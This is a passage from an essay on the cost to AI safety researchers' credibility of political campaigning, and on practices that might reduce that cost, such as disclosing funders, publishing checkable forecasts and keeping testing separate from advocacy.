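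The harm to colleagues is the easiest to overlook. In the last row of the table, the campaigners lose only 1 point of their own influence and gain 2, so campaigning looks worthwhile to them, but their colleagues' losses leave the field worse off overall. This problem of shared reputation is worst where audiences can't tell researchers apart.

Researchers also need to consider whose trust they would lose. In the experiments on political statements, most of the loss was among people on the other political side. Hashim wrote the morning after the election that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes, so passing a law could depend on four Republican senators, and in that case losing Republicans' trust would matter most.

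A campaign that makes the law less likely to pass fails the test even if it damages nobody's credibility. Leicht thinks the spending in the New York primary had this kind of effect, because congressional leaders began encouraging members not to take positions on AI.

Nobody has measured most of the quantities in the test. The experiments estimate how ratings of a speaker change, and a 10% lower rating doesn't necessarily mean 10% less influence. The test is more useful for finding out why two people disagree. For example, Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that regulating AI too little would be vastly worse than regulating it too much. If so, the current law is very valuable, but so is any later law that researchers might help to pass. High stakes multiply both sides of the inequality, so they don't determine which is larger.

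### Practices that could reduce the cost

Researchers can also try to lose less credibility for the same amount of campaigning. Keeping personal politics apart from professional statements has the strongest direct support of any practice. In the experiments on endorsements and tweets, partisan signals lowered opponents' trust in scientists and did little to raise supporters' trust. But researchers have to avoid the signals altogether, because saying that they speak as private citizens may not help, as the climate scientists Messling and colleagues interviewed had found. Larger donations to American candidates are also on the public record. Following this advice is a considerable sacrifice, since researchers give up part of an ordinary citizen's political life.

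There is reasonable but indirect evidence that disclosing funders and employers helps protect credibility. Studies of tone and motive suggest that people forgive advocacy more readily when it is open, and many people already suspect that funders influence results. A researcher at an AI company should disclose any shares in it as well as the salary.

When researchers disclose their funders, some listeners will discount the message immediately. Leicht reported in 2025 that senior Trump officials were watching where safety groups got their money and readily dismissed advice they could link to the main funders. But because those officials were already looking for the links, researchers gained little by not disclosing them.

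Disclosure is especially important when someone else delivers the message. ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one collaboration it paid for drew 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Viewers trust a presenter they know, and if they don't realise that a campaign group paid for the video, they will give the warning too much weight.

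Most AI safety researchers would probably agree that they should say which of their claims are findings and which are preferences. An evaluator might write, "The model broke into four of our ten test networks. We would delay its release, because we think the possible damage outweighs the benefits." A reader who cares more about the benefits can still accept the finding while rejecting the recommendation.

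The evidence for stating findings separately from preferences is mixed. Doing so would have avoided much of the confusion over masks in 2020, but Elliott and colleagues found that scientists who disclosed their values tended to lose some credibility. Journalists may also quote the preference without the finding. The best arguments for the practice are that it is honest and that people react worse when they discover a hidden value judgement later.

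Publishing checkable forecasts has good theoretical support. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be an expert who is right 80% of the time or a guesser who is right half the time. If the forecaster gets eight of ten yes-or-no questions right, the listener should be about 87% sure that the forecaster is the expert, compared with about 10% if only five are right. Listeners can therefore learn more about a forecaster from ten questions about next year's AI models than from decades without a catastrophe.

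Forecasters risk their reputations when they publish predictions that can be scored, which is why the practice is informative. But it takes time, and it is unclear how many politicians would check the scores. A good record of predicting next year's models is also weaker evidence that a forecaster is right about whether AI will eventually escape human control. Researchers can make their warnings somewhat easier to judge by saying, before they run a test, which result would worry them and which would reassure them.

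AI safety researchers can divide roles between organisations, so that those that test models or assess evidence don't also run campaigns. The IPCC's long record provides moderate support for this approach. The division fails if the organisations share donors, directors and offices, because critics will treat them as one. Running separate organisations also costs money, and testers have to keep quiet about laws they may know more about than anyone else.

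In *The Flood*, Leicht recommends dividing advocacy more widely, among many groups and funders who disagree with one another and appeal to different politicians. He argues that opponents can easily campaign against a few closely linked groups. The drawback is that politicians will hear contradictory advice from people who all claim to represent AI safety. Leicht would accept that, since he doesn't think anyone knows the best policy yet.

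The ozone treaty and the partisan split over climate change offer historical support for working with both parties, but the two cases also differed in many other ways. In the Senate, working with both parties is close to a practical necessity. It can mean accepting weaker laws or unwelcome trades, such as the one in the Trahan-Obernolte bill. Public First found in 2026 that funding candidates from both parties doesn't guarantee allies in both.

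*AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026), another LessWrong post, argues that people worry too much about partisan support. It claims that when a cause is already popular, adopting it improves a partisan's image without hurting the cause's, so donors should fund groups on the left and the right. It cites Trump's retreats on tariffs and on his immigration operation in Minneapolis, both of which followed intense partisan criticism.

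These examples concern the popularity of a policy, not the credibility of experts. In Zhang's experiment, Trump supporters lost trust in Nature but didn't measurably lose belief in its statement about climate change. So partisan groups might help AI regulation even if researchers who joined them lost credibility. This favours leaving partisan work to political organisations.

### If opponents will attack anyway

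Many campaigners reply that this care will not protect researchers, because opponents with money or power at stake will attack them whatever they do. Good evidence supports this. Kennedy dismissed vaccine advisers who had played no part in the disputes over masks and schools, and governments have obstructed the IPCC even though it recommends no policies. Johnston writes that in September 2026 critics accused people who warn about AI of promoting a left-wing or globalist agenda, or of trying to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. It is hard to imagine conduct that would have satisfied all of these critics.

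If the objection is right, researchers should count only the credibility they would lose by campaigning beyond what they would lose anyway. Suppose opponents' attacks would destroy 25% of their credibility if they stayed silent and 30% if they campaigned. If their later warnings would raise a law's chances by 10 percentage points at full credibility, campaigning reduces that effect by only an extra half a point. A campaign that raises a law's chances by 2 points now is then worthwhile, although it seemed not to be when the whole 30% loss, or 3 points, was counted against it.

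But the extra loss of credibility isn't always small, because researchers' conduct can make an attack more convincing. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him to lead its public engagement. According to Transformer, clips had surfaced of a podcast on which he called burning down AI labs the right response to the AI race. Sherman said he regretted the language. Opponents would have criticised the center anyway, but without the clips, undecided people would have had less reason to listen to the criticism.

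Researchers who expect attacks gain more from publishing evidence that outsiders can check, such as test results and complete lists of donors, than from staying silent. They also need more than one funder and more than one way to examine new models. Otherwise a company or a government could stop their work without having to convince anyone that it was wrong.
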